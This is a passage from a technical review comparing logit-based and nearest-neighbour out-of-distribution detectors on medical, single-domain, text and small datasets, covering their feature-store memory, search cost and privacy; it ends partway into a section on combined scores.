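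On PhaKIR, most of the results are worse than chance. The classifier gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on ID frames but 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs. The features of the pig frames lay mostly near the grasper class, which is a problem for distance scores too. The classifier also confidently labelled many polyp images "no instrument", which is correct for 990 of the 1,000 polyp images. They count as OOD because they show a different part of the body.

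The choice of ID frames may also hurt kNN on PhaKIR. The training frames came from four operations and the ID test frames came from a fifth, so even the ID test frames may be far from the stored features.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detection works well on medical images because there are few classes and the images vary little. The features may then form compact regions, which makes distances more informative. They did not test this explanation. Pixel brightness does vary less in the medical datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.148 for MIDOG and 0.149 for PhaKIR, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. But low variety alone does not guarantee success, since kNN's far-OOD AUROC is 90% on one of these two medical datasets and 38% on the other.

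### New classes and new sources

MIDOG's near-OOD images can be used to separate the effect of a new cancer type from that of a new scanner or staining. Five of the seven near-OOD groups differ from the ID images in scanner or staining as well as in cancer type. On these, kNN has an average AUROC of 63.5%, compared with 56.4% for energy and 55.5% for softmax. The other two groups come from the same institute as the ID images, with the same scanner and staining. On these two, kNN no longer leads: it and softmax both average 56.9%, and energy averages 57.9%. The one-point difference means little because the test has only 251 ID images.

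The best detector in *OpenMIBOOD*, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, shows the same pattern more strongly. Its average AUROC falls from 99.5% on the five groups to 72.6% on the other two. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute its strength to early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on eight datasets, each with a single kind of image: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset as same-domain OOD data, and used digits, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays as different-domain OOD data.

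The table shows FPR95 followed by AUROC, averaged over the eight datasets. FPR95 here counts ID images wrongly flagged, not OOD images accepted.

| Network | OOD images | Softmax | Energy | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | different domain | 51.3 / 81.0 | 52.7 / 81.7 | 35.0 / 87.4 |
| ResNet-50 | withheld classes | 73.0 / 73.0 | 73.9 / 72.9 | 70.3 / 72.2 |
| DINOv2 (fine-tuned) | different domain | 52.5 / 76.5 | 47.7 / 79.8 | 31.9 / 87.7 |
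| DINOv2 (fine-tuned) | withheld classes | 73.0 / 71.4 | 70.7 / 72.6 | 66.9 / 72.6 |

kNN clearly leads on both networks when the domain changes. On withheld classes, the AUROCs are within about one point of each other, and all the scores are poor.

Even when the out-of-distribution inputs come from a different domain, kNN's lead over energy depends on the training data. With the ResNet-50, about nine-tenths of kNN's FPR95 advantage comes from the two tissue datasets and the satellite images. On colon tissue, kNN's FPR95 is 13.3% and energy's is 70.7%. On clothing, food and yoga poses, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point.

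### Why narrow training data can hide a change of domain

If all the training images come from one microscope, information about the microscope does not help to distinguish the classes, so cross-entropy training does not encourage the network to represent it. The features then vary mainly in the few directions that separate the classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

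Their theorem describes when this makes ID and OOD images hard to tell apart by distance. It assumes two things:

1. In the class-related directions, OOD features differ from ID features by only a small amount, ε.
2. In all other directions, both ID and OOD features are small, with an average squared length of at most τ².

The theorem then states that the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' kNN scores is at most about ε + 4τ². This distance is the average amount by which the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other.

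For logits, the last layer reduces the second part further, because its weights also lie mostly in the class-related directions. If η is the largest factor by which the last layer can pass on a difference in the other directions, the bound for energy is:

size of the last-layer weights × ε + η × τ

For softmax, the last term is at most twice as large. When η is close to zero, a difference in the features may not appear in the logits.

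Detection can be good even when scores differ only slightly, because AUROC depends on their order. In the earlier example of cats and trucks, suppose the collapsed features of ordinary cats stay within a normalised distance of 0.02 from (10, 1, 0). An OOD image with features (10, 1, 1) has the same logits as (10, 1, 0) but is 0.10 away from it. kNN could detect this image easily, while every logit-based score would miss it. The theorem therefore does not prove that kNN fails on collapsed features, and the result for logits helps explain why logit-based scores can do worse.

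The proof also has a gap. It bounds the effect of the other directions on the kNN distance by a term proportional to τ, but the theorem's term is proportional to τ², which is much smaller when τ is small.

To test for collapse, Yang, Kar and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If ten directions vary equally and the rest not at all, the effective rank is 10. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on colon tissue, with six training classes, the effective rank was only 5.2. On six of the eight datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were rocks, with an effective rank of 308 for five classes, and waste, with 79 for six.

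The researchers also measured the size of features outside the main class-related directions. OOD features were larger there on average than ID features in 28 of 30 train–test splits of the six collapsed datasets, and in all ten splits of the other two. The difference between domains therefore lies partly outside the main class-related directions, and training has not removed it completely.

The link between collapse and poor detection is less clear. kNN's average FPR95 for different-domain images was worse on rocks and waste (46.1%) than on the collapsed datasets (31.3%), the opposite of what we would expect if collapse were the main problem. Rocks are not an ideal control, however, because that dataset has only 1,245 training images and its classifier was 66.5% accurate.

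### Restoring the missing information

Yang, Kar and colleagues propose a training method that gives the network a reason to keep information unrelated to the classes:

1. Run each training image through an unchanged DINOv2 network.
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ from its features.
3. Train the ResNet-50 to classify the image and, through a temporary extra output, to predict what remains of the DINOv2 features.
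4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra output after training.

This reduced kNN's FPR95 from 35.0% to 22.7% and energy's from 52.7% to 41.7% on images from a different domain. On withheld classes, kNN's FPR95 fell only from 70.3% to 68.4%, while energy's fell from 73.9% to 67.5%, slightly lower than kNN's.

The effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, as the theory predicts. But the network also learned from DINOv2, which was trained on far more varied images, so the higher rank may not have caused the improvement. On the waste dataset, the average effective rank fell, but kNN improved slightly.

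Supervised contrastive training helped kNN greatly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its effect here was mixed. It worsened kNN's FPR95 from 35.0% to 44.4% on different-domain images and improved it from 70.3% to 64.7% on withheld classes. Most of the increase on different-domain images came from the rock and waste datasets, two of the three smallest, while results on food and satellite images improved. These results fit Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's conclusion that the learned features largely determine how well detection works.

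Collapse could also explain much of the medical pattern, since MIDOG, PhaKIR and OASIS-3 all come from narrow sources. A network that only has to distinguish healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease may produce logits that barely change with scan type, while its features still change. Compact features, like neural collapse, can help or hurt detection, so Gutbrod and colleagues can be right to see them as an advantage and Yang, Kar and colleagues to see them as a danger. Measuring the effective rank of the *OpenMIBOOD* networks would help test whether collapse explains the medical pattern.

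### Text

Text classifiers built on language models also produce features and logits, so the same scores apply. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained on English text, and averaged results over five training runs. The table gives AUROC, with the last two rows averaged over six pairs of ID and OOD data.

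| ID texts | OOD texts | Softmax | Energy | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, seven topics | withheld topics | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| News headlines, seven topics | tweets | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| News headlines, seven topics | other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| News headlines, seven topics | random words from the same topics | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | posts on other subjects | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
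| Reviews from one source | reviews from another source | 81.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 |

kNN beats softmax and energy on every pair of datasets in the study. Its lead over energy is again small for new subjects from the same source, at 2.5 points for headlines and 0.9 for newsgroup posts. It is 11 points for reviews from another source, such as restaurant reviews given to a classifier of film reviews.

Both sets of reviews have the same two labels, positive and negative, so a review from another source is not OOD under the usual definition. kNN's large lead therefore helps only operators who want a warning when the source of the reviews changes.

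### Fine-tuning a language model

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compares kNN on a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned with cross-entropy to kNN on the original, frozen model. The table shows FPR95, here the share of OOD texts accepted, followed by AUROC.

| ID texts | OOD texts | kNN, fine-tuned | kNN, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | sentence pairs (RTE) | 41.0 / 92.2 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
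| Newsgroup posts | film reviews (IMDB) | 29.2 / 95.1 | 1.9 / 98.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | shorter film reviews (SST-2) | 74.1 / 86.5 | 21.0 / 96.7 |
| News headlines | withheld topics | 46.5 / 92.5 | 84.5 / 81.6 |

The frozen model was better than the fine-tuned one on all eight pairs where the domain changed, but much worse on withheld news topics. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a pretrained model groups texts by domain, while fine-tuning splits the ID domain into separate classes. OOD texts can then fall between those classes.

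The pattern is similar for DINOv2 on images. In the single-domain study, the Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 1.1% for different-domain images but 81.2% for withheld classes. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that large frozen image and text models support strong detectors that need no class labels.

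Softmax and energy scores can't be computed for a frozen language model until someone trains a classification layer for the task. This makes it hard to measure directly whether fine-tuning changes their ranking against kNN, but fine-tuning can change the size of kNN's lead. Uppaal and colleagues found that distance-based detection got worse as fine-tuning continued, even as classification accuracy rose.

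Two studies report different kNN results on the same datasets. With IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data, Baran and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.8% for kNN and 84.3% for energy on a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. Uppaal and colleagues report 86.5% for kNN, only 2.2 points above Baran and colleagues' energy result. The studies used different fine-tuning schedules, which may help explain the disagreement, and they may also have used different values of k.

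More recent results are less favourable to both types of score. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies them to text embeddings to detect unsafe inputs to language models. On six toxicity tests, kNN had AUROCs between 77% and 84%, compared with 51% to 59% for energy, but kNN's FPR95 was still between 81% and 94%. kNN trailed energy on five of six other tests, with an AUROC as low as 22%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also reports very high FPR95s for logit-based scores on BART, another language model, after training on sentence pairs. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes OOD detection designed for language as underexplored. It notes that image methods are hard to transfer, especially to models that generate text, because words are ordered and depend on one another.

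### Small training sets

With few training images, a classifier can become confident for poor reasons, and a neighbour search has fewer examples to compare with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tests both problems, but it searches for neighbours among the logits instead of the penultimate features. It leaves the logits unnormalised and uses k = 5 for MNIST and k = 10 for CIFAR-10.

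For MNIST, the researchers trained LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits. The OOD images showed clothing or other written characters. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on 5,000 images.

They also trained Bayesian versions of these networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of one value. To score an image, they drew 500 sets of weights and averaged the resulting logits. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD datasets.

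| ID data | Training images | Softmax entropy | Maximum logit | kNN on logits | Maximum logit, Bayesian | kNN on logits, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 46.8 | 41.4 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 84.6 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 73.3 | 50.4 | 85.4 | 93.5 | 86.5 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 96.4 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 92.6 | 81.3 |

On MNIST with ordinary networks, shrinking the training set from 5,000 to 500 images lowers the AUROC of kNN by about six points. The AUROC of the maximum logit drops by 35 points, to below chance. Its worst result is 5.6% on Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, where kNN reaches 99.1%.

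Such a low AUROC means that the unfamiliar characters usually produced higher top logits than the digits. The distance to the nearest stored logits can detect logits that are too high as well as too low. If the stored logits are all near (10, 0), an image with logits (20, 0) counts as very familiar by its maximum logit but is about 10 away from its neighbours.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking reverses, and the neighbour search scores about nine points below the maximum logit. The network was pretrained, so its logits may have been more reliable than those of a small network trained from scratch. The paper's modified score, kNN+, also uses the distances to each class and reaches 90.3%, nearly matching the maximum logit.

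Bayesian averaging also changes the ranking on MNIST. It raises the maximum logit's AUROC at every training size, including by 48 points with 500 training images, but barely affects kNN. kNN therefore led on the ordinary networks largely because their maximum logits were unreliable.

These results do not show how well ordinary kNN on penultimate features works with little training data, but the image studies above give some evidence. OASIS-3 has only 857 training scans, and kNN detected its near-OOD scans with an AUROC of 97.7%. In the single-domain study, the rocks, yoga poses and waste datasets each had fewer than 2,500 training images. For different-domain images, kNN's FPR95 was 10.2 points lower than energy's on rocks and 3.3 points lower on waste, but only 0.2 points lower on yoga poses. For withheld yoga poses, kNN was worse than energy, with an FPR95 of 83.2% compared with 75.3%.

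## The cost of storing and searching training features

A logit-based detector needs almost nothing beyond the classifier, whereas a kNN detector also has to store the training features and search them for every new image. The memory and search time depend mainly on the size of the training set. The stored features take about twice as much memory as the network for CIFAR-10, and about 100 times as much for ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

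### Memory

An ordinary 32-bit number takes four bytes, so a store of N training images with d features each takes:

memory = N × d × 4 bytes

| Training set and network | Images (N) | Features (d) | Feature store | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 512 | 102 MB | about 45 MB |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 1,281,167 | 768 | 3.9 GB | about 350 MB |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-B | 1,281,167 | 1,024 | 5.2 GB | about 350 MB |
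| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 1,281,167 | 2,048 | 10.5 GB | about 100 MB |

The last layer of the ResNet-50, which produces the logits, has 1,000 × 2,048 weights and takes about 8 MB. The classifier needs that layer anyway, so a logit-based score adds no memory. The store of training features used for nearest-neighbour detection grows with the training data. With ten times as many images, it would take 105 GB, while the ResNet-50 would still take 100 MB.

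### Search

For normalised features, comparing a new image with one stored image takes a dot product of d multiplications and additions. An exact search compares it with all of them:

work per image = N × d multiply-adds

For ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the search takes 2.6 billion multiply-adds, about 64% of the roughly 4.1 billion in the forward pass. With a ViT-B/16, it takes about one billion, or about 6% of the roughly 17.5 billion in the forward pass. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it takes 26 million, less than 5% of the forward pass.

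The detector can find the k-th smallest distance by keeping a running list of the k smallest so far, instead of sorting all the distances. Sun and colleagues found that k had little effect on speed when k was below about 1,000.

Counting operations leaves out the time needed to read the stored features from memory. Searching for one image's nearest neighbours requires reading all 10.5 GB and uses each number once. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second takes at least 10.5 ms to do this, however fast it can multiply. If 200 images arrive together, the card can read each number once and use it 200 times, which reduces the reading time to about 0.05 ms per image.

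### Why measured times disagree

With an ImageNet ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 ms per image for softmax and 10.31 ms for kNN with the full set of stored training features, an increase of 46%. Zhang and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, but they timed batches of 200 images on one 24 GB graphics card and averaged five runs after a warm-up. They list kNN among the methods that can increase inference time by orders of magnitude.

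Two other studies also let readers isolate the search time. Yang and colleagues report 0.34 ms per image for a 105 MB store holding 1% of the ImageNet features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kNN took 7.01 seconds to score the 5,500 test texts in CLINC150, a collection of short user requests, excluding the time to compute their features. The table compares the search speeds, assuming 768 features per text.

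| Source | Multiply-adds per search | Search time per input | Multiply-adds per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, full ImageNet store | 2,624 million | 3.27 ms | 802 billion |
| Yang and colleagues, 1% of ImageNet | 26 million | 0.34 ms | 77 billion |
| Gulati and colleagues, CLINC150 | 12 million | 1.27 ms | 9 billion |

The fastest search performed almost 90 times as many operations per second as the slowest, so the number of operations alone is a poor predictor of search time.

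Searching the full ImageNet store for one image in 3.27 ms would require reading about 3,200 GB per second. Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre card when the kNN paper appeared, reads about 2,000. Sun and colleagues therefore probably searched for many images at once and divided the time by the number of images. Their 7.04 ms for the network, however, is long for a ResNet-50 that processes large batches. If batching cut that to 1 ms, the same 3.27 ms search would more than quadruple the total time instead of adding 46%.

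Sun and colleagues used IndexFlatL2, an exact index from the search library Faiss, which runs on the CPU unless the user moves it to a GPU. Suppose the GPU performs eight trillion multiply-adds per second and the CPU performs 500 billion. For a batch of 200 images, the forward pass then takes about 0.1 seconds. The search takes 0.07 seconds on the GPU but just over one second on the CPU. Running the search on the CPU could therefore explain an increase of one order of magnitude.

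**Implementation.** Zhang and colleagues also place ASH among the slow methods, although it only changes some activations of one image. Yang and colleagues report that it takes less than 0.001 ms. Estimates for the Mahalanobis distance differ even more, from about 29 ms added per image in the experiments by Sun and colleagues to about 0.01 ms according to Yang and colleagues. A direct calculation multiplies by the 2,048 × 2,048 inverse covariance matrix once for each of the 1,000 classes, which takes about four billion multiply-adds. Transforming the image's features once and comparing them with class averages transformed in advance takes about six million. Sun and colleagues may have used the direct calculation.

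The percentage slowdown from kNN depends partly on the speed of the network. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* undoes rotations and similar changes by trying many versions of an image and keeping the one with the most in-distribution score. Replacing energy with kNN made this 26% slower for a small MNIST network that took 0.89 ms per image with energy, but only 4% slower for a 3D-shape classifier that took 35.84 ms. The 3D dataset also had a much smaller store of training features, so the slower network accounts for only part of the difference.

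Logit-based scores are fast in all these studies. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) measured four networks and found that the softmax score added at most 1% to the time of a forward pass and the energy score at most 5%. The Mahalanobis distance added 18% on a ResNet-50 and 112% on a ViT-B/16.

Operators should measure kNN search time on the intended hardware, with the batch size the system will use. If a camera sends one picture at a time, the system has to read all the stored training features for each picture, while a service that processes uploads overnight can use each read for hundreds of pictures.

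### Ways to reduce the cost

The table shows what several methods would save for ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The settings for product quantisation and inverted lists are examples.

| Method | Memory | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full store, 32-bit numbers | 10.5 GB | 2,624 million multiply-adds |
| Full store, 16-bit numbers | 5.2 GB | 2,624 million multiply-adds |
| Product quantisation, 256 bytes per image | 0.33 GB | 328 million additions |
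| Inverted lists, searching 64 of 4,096 | 10.5 GB | 49 million multiply-adds |
| Random 1% of images | 0.1 GB | 26 million multiply-adds |
| One average per class | 0.008 GB | 2 million multiply-adds |

Reducing the feature store or speeding up the search can change the distances, so the operator has to set the detection threshold again using the new setup.

### Random subsets

The simplest method is to store a random sample of the training features. With 1% of the ImageNet features and k = 10 instead of 1,000, Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 ms per image, the same as for softmax. The average FPR95 was 54.32%, compared with 54.68% for the full store. With supervised contrastive training, the average was 39.18% for the sample and 38.47% for the full store.

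Little changed because k shrank in proportion to the training set. The 1,000th nearest of 1,281,167 images and the 10th nearest of 12,812 are both at the distance within which about 0.08% of the training data lies, so the two distances are similar on average. The smaller sample makes the distance noisier, because the number of sampled images within a fixed distance varies by about 1/√k, which is 3% for k = 1,000 and 32% for k = 10. But in a space with D dimensions, this number grows with the D-th power of the distance, so a 32% error in the number is only about a 32%/D error in the distance. If the features effectively vary in 20 directions, the error in the distance is about 1.6%.

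Random sampling is riskier when some classes are rare. A class with 30 training images has a 74% chance of losing all of them in a 1% sample, and the detector may then flag ordinary images of that class as out-of-distribution. Sampling a fixed number of images from each class avoids this.

### Conflicting results for small stores

Yang and colleagues report that kNN works much less well with a small store. The table shows its AUROC, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

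| ImageNet network | 1% stored | 10% stored | 100% stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.8 | 37.0 | 77.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.9 |

They conclude that kNN is extremely sensitive to the amount of stored data. However, they do not state which k they used or whether they reduced it for the smaller stores, which could greatly affect the result. If k stayed at 1,000, the neighbourhood would contain about 0.08% of the full store, less than one class. In the 1% store, it would contain almost 8% of the images, equivalent to about 78 classes. The score would then depend on the general region of the feature space and be a poor measure of how well an image fits any class.

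A fixed k could explain why the full store gave the best result on all three networks. It explains less naturally why the two transformers had lower AUROC at 10% than at 1%. The neighbourhood shrinks steadily as the store grows, so AUROC would have to fall and then rise as it shrinks.

Three comparisons suggest that the choice of k or another detail of the kNN detector is to blame, and that a 1% store can work:

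- Both studies tested a ResNet-50 with a 1% store on Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places. On these four datasets, kNN's average AUROC was 84.6% in the experiments by Sun and colleagues but 78.5% in those by Yang and colleagues. This six-point gap is about as large as the loss that Yang and colleagues attribute to the smaller store, although the two networks were not identical.
- Kim and Yoon also stored 1% of the ImageNet features, with k = 3, and their kNN detector averaged 83.4% over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. Even if the other two networks had reached 100%, the ViT-B would have needed at least 50.2%. Its actual AUROC was probably much higher.
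- In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Mahalanobis++ barely changed on the ViT-B/16, with an AUROC of 84.1% at 1% and 84.8% with all the data. A small sample therefore contained enough information for another distance-based detector.

This evidence doesn't prove that a 1% store is safe for every transformer. Repeating the experiment with k reduced in proportion to the store would settle much of the disagreement. Until then, an operator who shrinks the store should choose k again and check the detector on validation images.

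### Lower precision

Storing features as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones halves the memory they need. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* does this for its kNN detector but does not measure the effect on detection. Even at 16 bits, the stored features increased the total size from 18.7 MB to 229.7 MB on MNIST, whereas a detector that uses class averages needed only 18.8 MB.

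Rounding the stored features to 16 bits should have very little effect on detection. It changes an ordinary number by at most about 0.05%, so it moves a normalised feature vector, which has length 1, by at most about 0.0005. A typical distance of 0.5 therefore changes by at most about 0.0005, or 0.001 if the new image's features are also rounded. This assumes that the software adds up the products in the distance calculation with higher precision, since rounding after every addition can cause larger errors.

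### Product quantisation

Product quantisation replaces each stored vector with a short code. Preparing the codes takes three steps:

1. Cut every stored vector into equal chunks, for example 256 chunks of eight numbers each.
2. For each chunk position, group the chunks of all the training images into 256 clusters and record the centre of each cluster.
3. Replace every chunk with the number of its nearest centre, which takes one byte.

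A stored image then takes 256 bytes instead of 8,192. To search for a new image, the detector takes two more steps:

1. Cut the new vector into chunks and compute the squared distance from each chunk to all 256 centres for its position. Save the results in a table.
2. For each stored image, look up the 256 distances that match its code and add them up. The total approximates the squared distance to that image.

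For example, with two chunks, if a stored image's code refers to table entries of 0.04 and 0.10, the approximate squared distance is their sum, 0.14, and the distance is about 0.37.

*OOD-DiskANN* (2022) describes a refinement called optimised product quantisation, which learns a rotation and applies it to all the vectors before splitting them into chunks. The rotation preserves every distance, but it can reduce the compression error by changing how information is divided between the chunks.

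The method compresses only the stored feature vectors, so a new image keeps its exact features. If compression moves every stored vector by at most 0.05, the distance to the k-th neighbour changes by at most 0.05, however unusual the new image is.

Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis (2020), in *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder*, measured how compressing feature vectors affects detection. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on images of one class and treated all other classes as anomalies. They scored each image by the squared distance between its 128-feature vector and that of the nearest training image. Compressing each vector into 32 four-bit chunks reduced its size from 512 bytes to 16.

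Average AUROC rose from 93.2% to 93.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and from 68.3% to 69.6% on CIFAR-10. Scoring was about four times faster. Codes with fewer than three bits per chunk clearly harmed detection, while the number of chunks mattered less.

Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis suggest that compression may help by smoothing out unusual variations in the training images. If so, it would probably help less in an ImageNet detector with k = 1,000, whose score depends less on individual images. The experiment also used small stores and no classifier features, so compression looks promising for kNN but still needs to be tested on the actual network.

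### Approximate search

An approximate search compares the new image with only some of the stored ones. Inverted lists do this by dividing the store into groups:

1. Cluster the stored vectors, for example into 4,096 groups, and keep a list of the members of each group.
2. Compare the new image with the 4,096 group centres.
3. Search only the lists of the nearest 64 groups.

For ImageNet, each list has an average of 313 images, so the search covers about 20,000 images. This takes one fifty-third of the work of an exact search, but it saves no memory unless the operator also compresses the vectors. A detector with a large k has to search more lists than one with a small k, because the searched lists must together contain at least k images and should contain nearly all the true neighbours.

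Graph-based search instead links every stored vector to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one vector, follows links to vectors that are closer to the new image, and stops when it finds no closer ones. With 32 four-byte links per image, the links would take an extra 164 MB of memory for ImageNet.

If the distances themselves are exact, missing some neighbours can only increase the k-th distance. An approximate search therefore never makes an OOD image appear closer to the training data than an exact search would, but it may make an ID image appear farther away. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, but it loosens the threshold and may let through more OOD images.

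Search methods may also work less well for the inputs that a detector is supposed to find. *Effective and General Distance Computation for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2024) studies faster searches that estimate the errors in their approximate distances. Two of its methods learn these estimates from example queries and perform significantly worse on queries from another distribution. Retraining with about 100 such queries largely fixes this, but an operator usually has no examples of future OOD images. A third method calculates its error limit with each query treated as fixed, and is less sensitive to this change in distribution. *OOD-DiskANN* presents a graph index designed for queries that differ from the stored data.

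Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can cover billions of images in milliseconds, but they used exact search in their experiments, so their results do not show how approximation affects detection. For small stores, a special index may not save time. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports no speedup from Faiss over a direct comparison on MNIST.

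### Class averages

Storing one average feature vector per class reduces the ImageNet store from 10.5 GB to about 8 MB. SHE compares an image with the average for its predicted class. The table shows how this can affect detection, comparing SHE's AUROC with kNN's in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

| ID dataset | SHE, near-OOD | kNN, near-OOD | SHE, far-OOD | kNN, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
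| CIFAR-100 | 78.95 | 80.18 | 76.92 | 82.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 89.81 | 93.16 |
| ImageNet-1K | 73.78 | 71.10 | 90.92 | 90.18 |

On CIFAR-10, SHE trails kNN by nine points on near-OOD data. SHE beats kNN only on ImageNet-1K, where kNN's full store of training features is by far the largest. In these tests, the full store therefore helps most where it is smallest. SHE also uses feature length, which kNN discards, so averaging alone does not explain the differences.

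The case for class averages is stronger for large pretrained networks, since they beat kNN on all eight backbones that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.

### Learned prototypes

A single average can represent a class poorly if the class contains distinct groups, such as photographs of a bird in flight and on the ground. Learned prototypes allow more than one vector per class and do not require class labels.

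Gulati and colleagues object to kNN because it stores the entire training set, which becomes impractical with the amounts of text used to train language models. They propose NNK-Means, which learns a smaller set of centres:

1. Choose the initial centres from the training features.
2. Describe each training text as a weighted sum of a few nearby centres, with no negative weights.
3. Move the centres to make these descriptions more accurate.
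4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres settle.

The OOD score of a new text measures how poorly the centres can reproduce its features. Ordinary k-means clustering is simpler because it assigns each text to just one centre.

The table compares these methods with kNN. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and the AUROCs shown use three of them as ID data. The times are for scoring the whole test set on an Nvidia V100 graphics card.

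| Detector | CLINC150 AUROC | CLINC150 time | AG News AUROC | AG News time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 97.89 | 7.01 s | 93.09 | 18.50 s |
| k-means | 97.89 | 0.72 s | 93.49 | 0.89 s |
| NNK-Means | 98.16 | 0.60 s | 93.22 | 1.44 s |
| Mahalanobis | 97.81 | 0.64 s | 92.10 | 0.02 s |

On CLINC150, NNK-Means replaced 15,000 stored texts with 2,000 centres. A version that removes rarely used centres needed fewer than 100 centres on one split of the 20 Newsgroups dataset, with a similar AUROC.

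However, most of the savings do not depend on the new method. Ordinary k-means matched kNN on CLINC150 with 2,000 centres. On AG News, it used 500 centres in place of about 85,000 articles and did slightly better than kNN. The comparison puts kNN at a disadvantage, because Gulati and colleagues fixed k at 1 but used validation data to choose the number of centres.

A smaller store does not guarantee a faster search. Gulati and colleagues also tested NNK-Means with a separate set of centres for each class. On CLINC150, which has 150 classes, this version took 85.67 seconds, 12 times as long as kNN, because the program processed the classes one after another.

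### Keeping the store up to date

Retraining or fine-tuning the network changes its features, so the operator has to recompute every stored vector from its training image. At the 7.04 ms per image that Sun and colleagues measured, this would take about two and a half hours for ImageNet on similar hardware, or less with efficient batching. A store holding 1% of the images would take about 90 seconds. The operator also has to choose the threshold and k again. Logit-based scores need a new threshold too, but setting it requires only a small set of held-out ID images.

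Rebuilding the store requires the training images. Someone who downloads a trained classifier may not have them, and a hospital may have to delete patient scans after a study ends. The operator can instead store features of other images from the same classes and source. About 13 images per class can be enough for ImageNet, so collecting such a set may be feasible.

A separate store also makes some corrections easier. If an image of an unknown object was included by mistake, the operator can delete its vector without retraining the network. With class averages, the operator would have to recalculate the average.

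### Privacy

Zhang and colleagues warn that kNN and SHE are vulnerable to privacy attacks because both methods use features of the training images. They do not measure the risk, which depends on what an attacker can access.

An attacker who can submit images and see exact scores may be able to tell whether a particular image is in the store. With k = 1, a stored image has a distance of zero, apart from rounding. With k = 1,000, adding or removing one image barely changes the score, so the score reveals much less. Reporting only whether an image passes the threshold reveals even less.

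Someone who obtains both the store and the network can compare a known photograph with every stored vector, or try to construct an image whose features match one of them. Normalisation offers little protection because it removes only the length of each vector. Compression removes more detail, but a compressed vector may still identify an image.

Storing an average over 1,000 images reveals less about any one of them than storing each image's features. But if a class contains scans from only one or two patients, its average may still reveal information about them. An operator who uses kNN with medical images or faces should therefore protect the feature store as carefully as the original images. Logit-based scores avoid this additional risk because they require no stored features, although a classifier's weights can also leak information about its training data.

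## Scores that combine logits and neighbours

Combining scores helps only if they fail on different inputs, as energy and nearest-neighbour distance do in the earlier example with cats and trucks. Energy rejects the short input but accepts the in-between and sideways ones, while distance accepts the short input and rejects the other two. A detector that uses both scores could catch all three, but not the look-alike.

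Suppose two scores follow bell curves with the same spread for ID and OOD images, and each has an AUROC of 80%. Adding them doubles the gap between the average ID and OOD scores. The spread grows by a factor of √(2 + 2r), where r is the correlation between the scores within each group of images. If r is 0, the sum has an AUROC of 88%. This falls to 84% at r = 0.4, 82% at r = 0.75 and 80% at r = 1, where the second score adds nothing. A poor second score can lower the AUROC, and one that is random noise with the same spread would lower it from 80% to 72%.

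### NNGuide

Park, Jung and Teoh, in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply an image's energy by its similarity to stored training images, and give more weight to stored images with high energy. Their method, NNGuide (2023), prepares its store in two steps:

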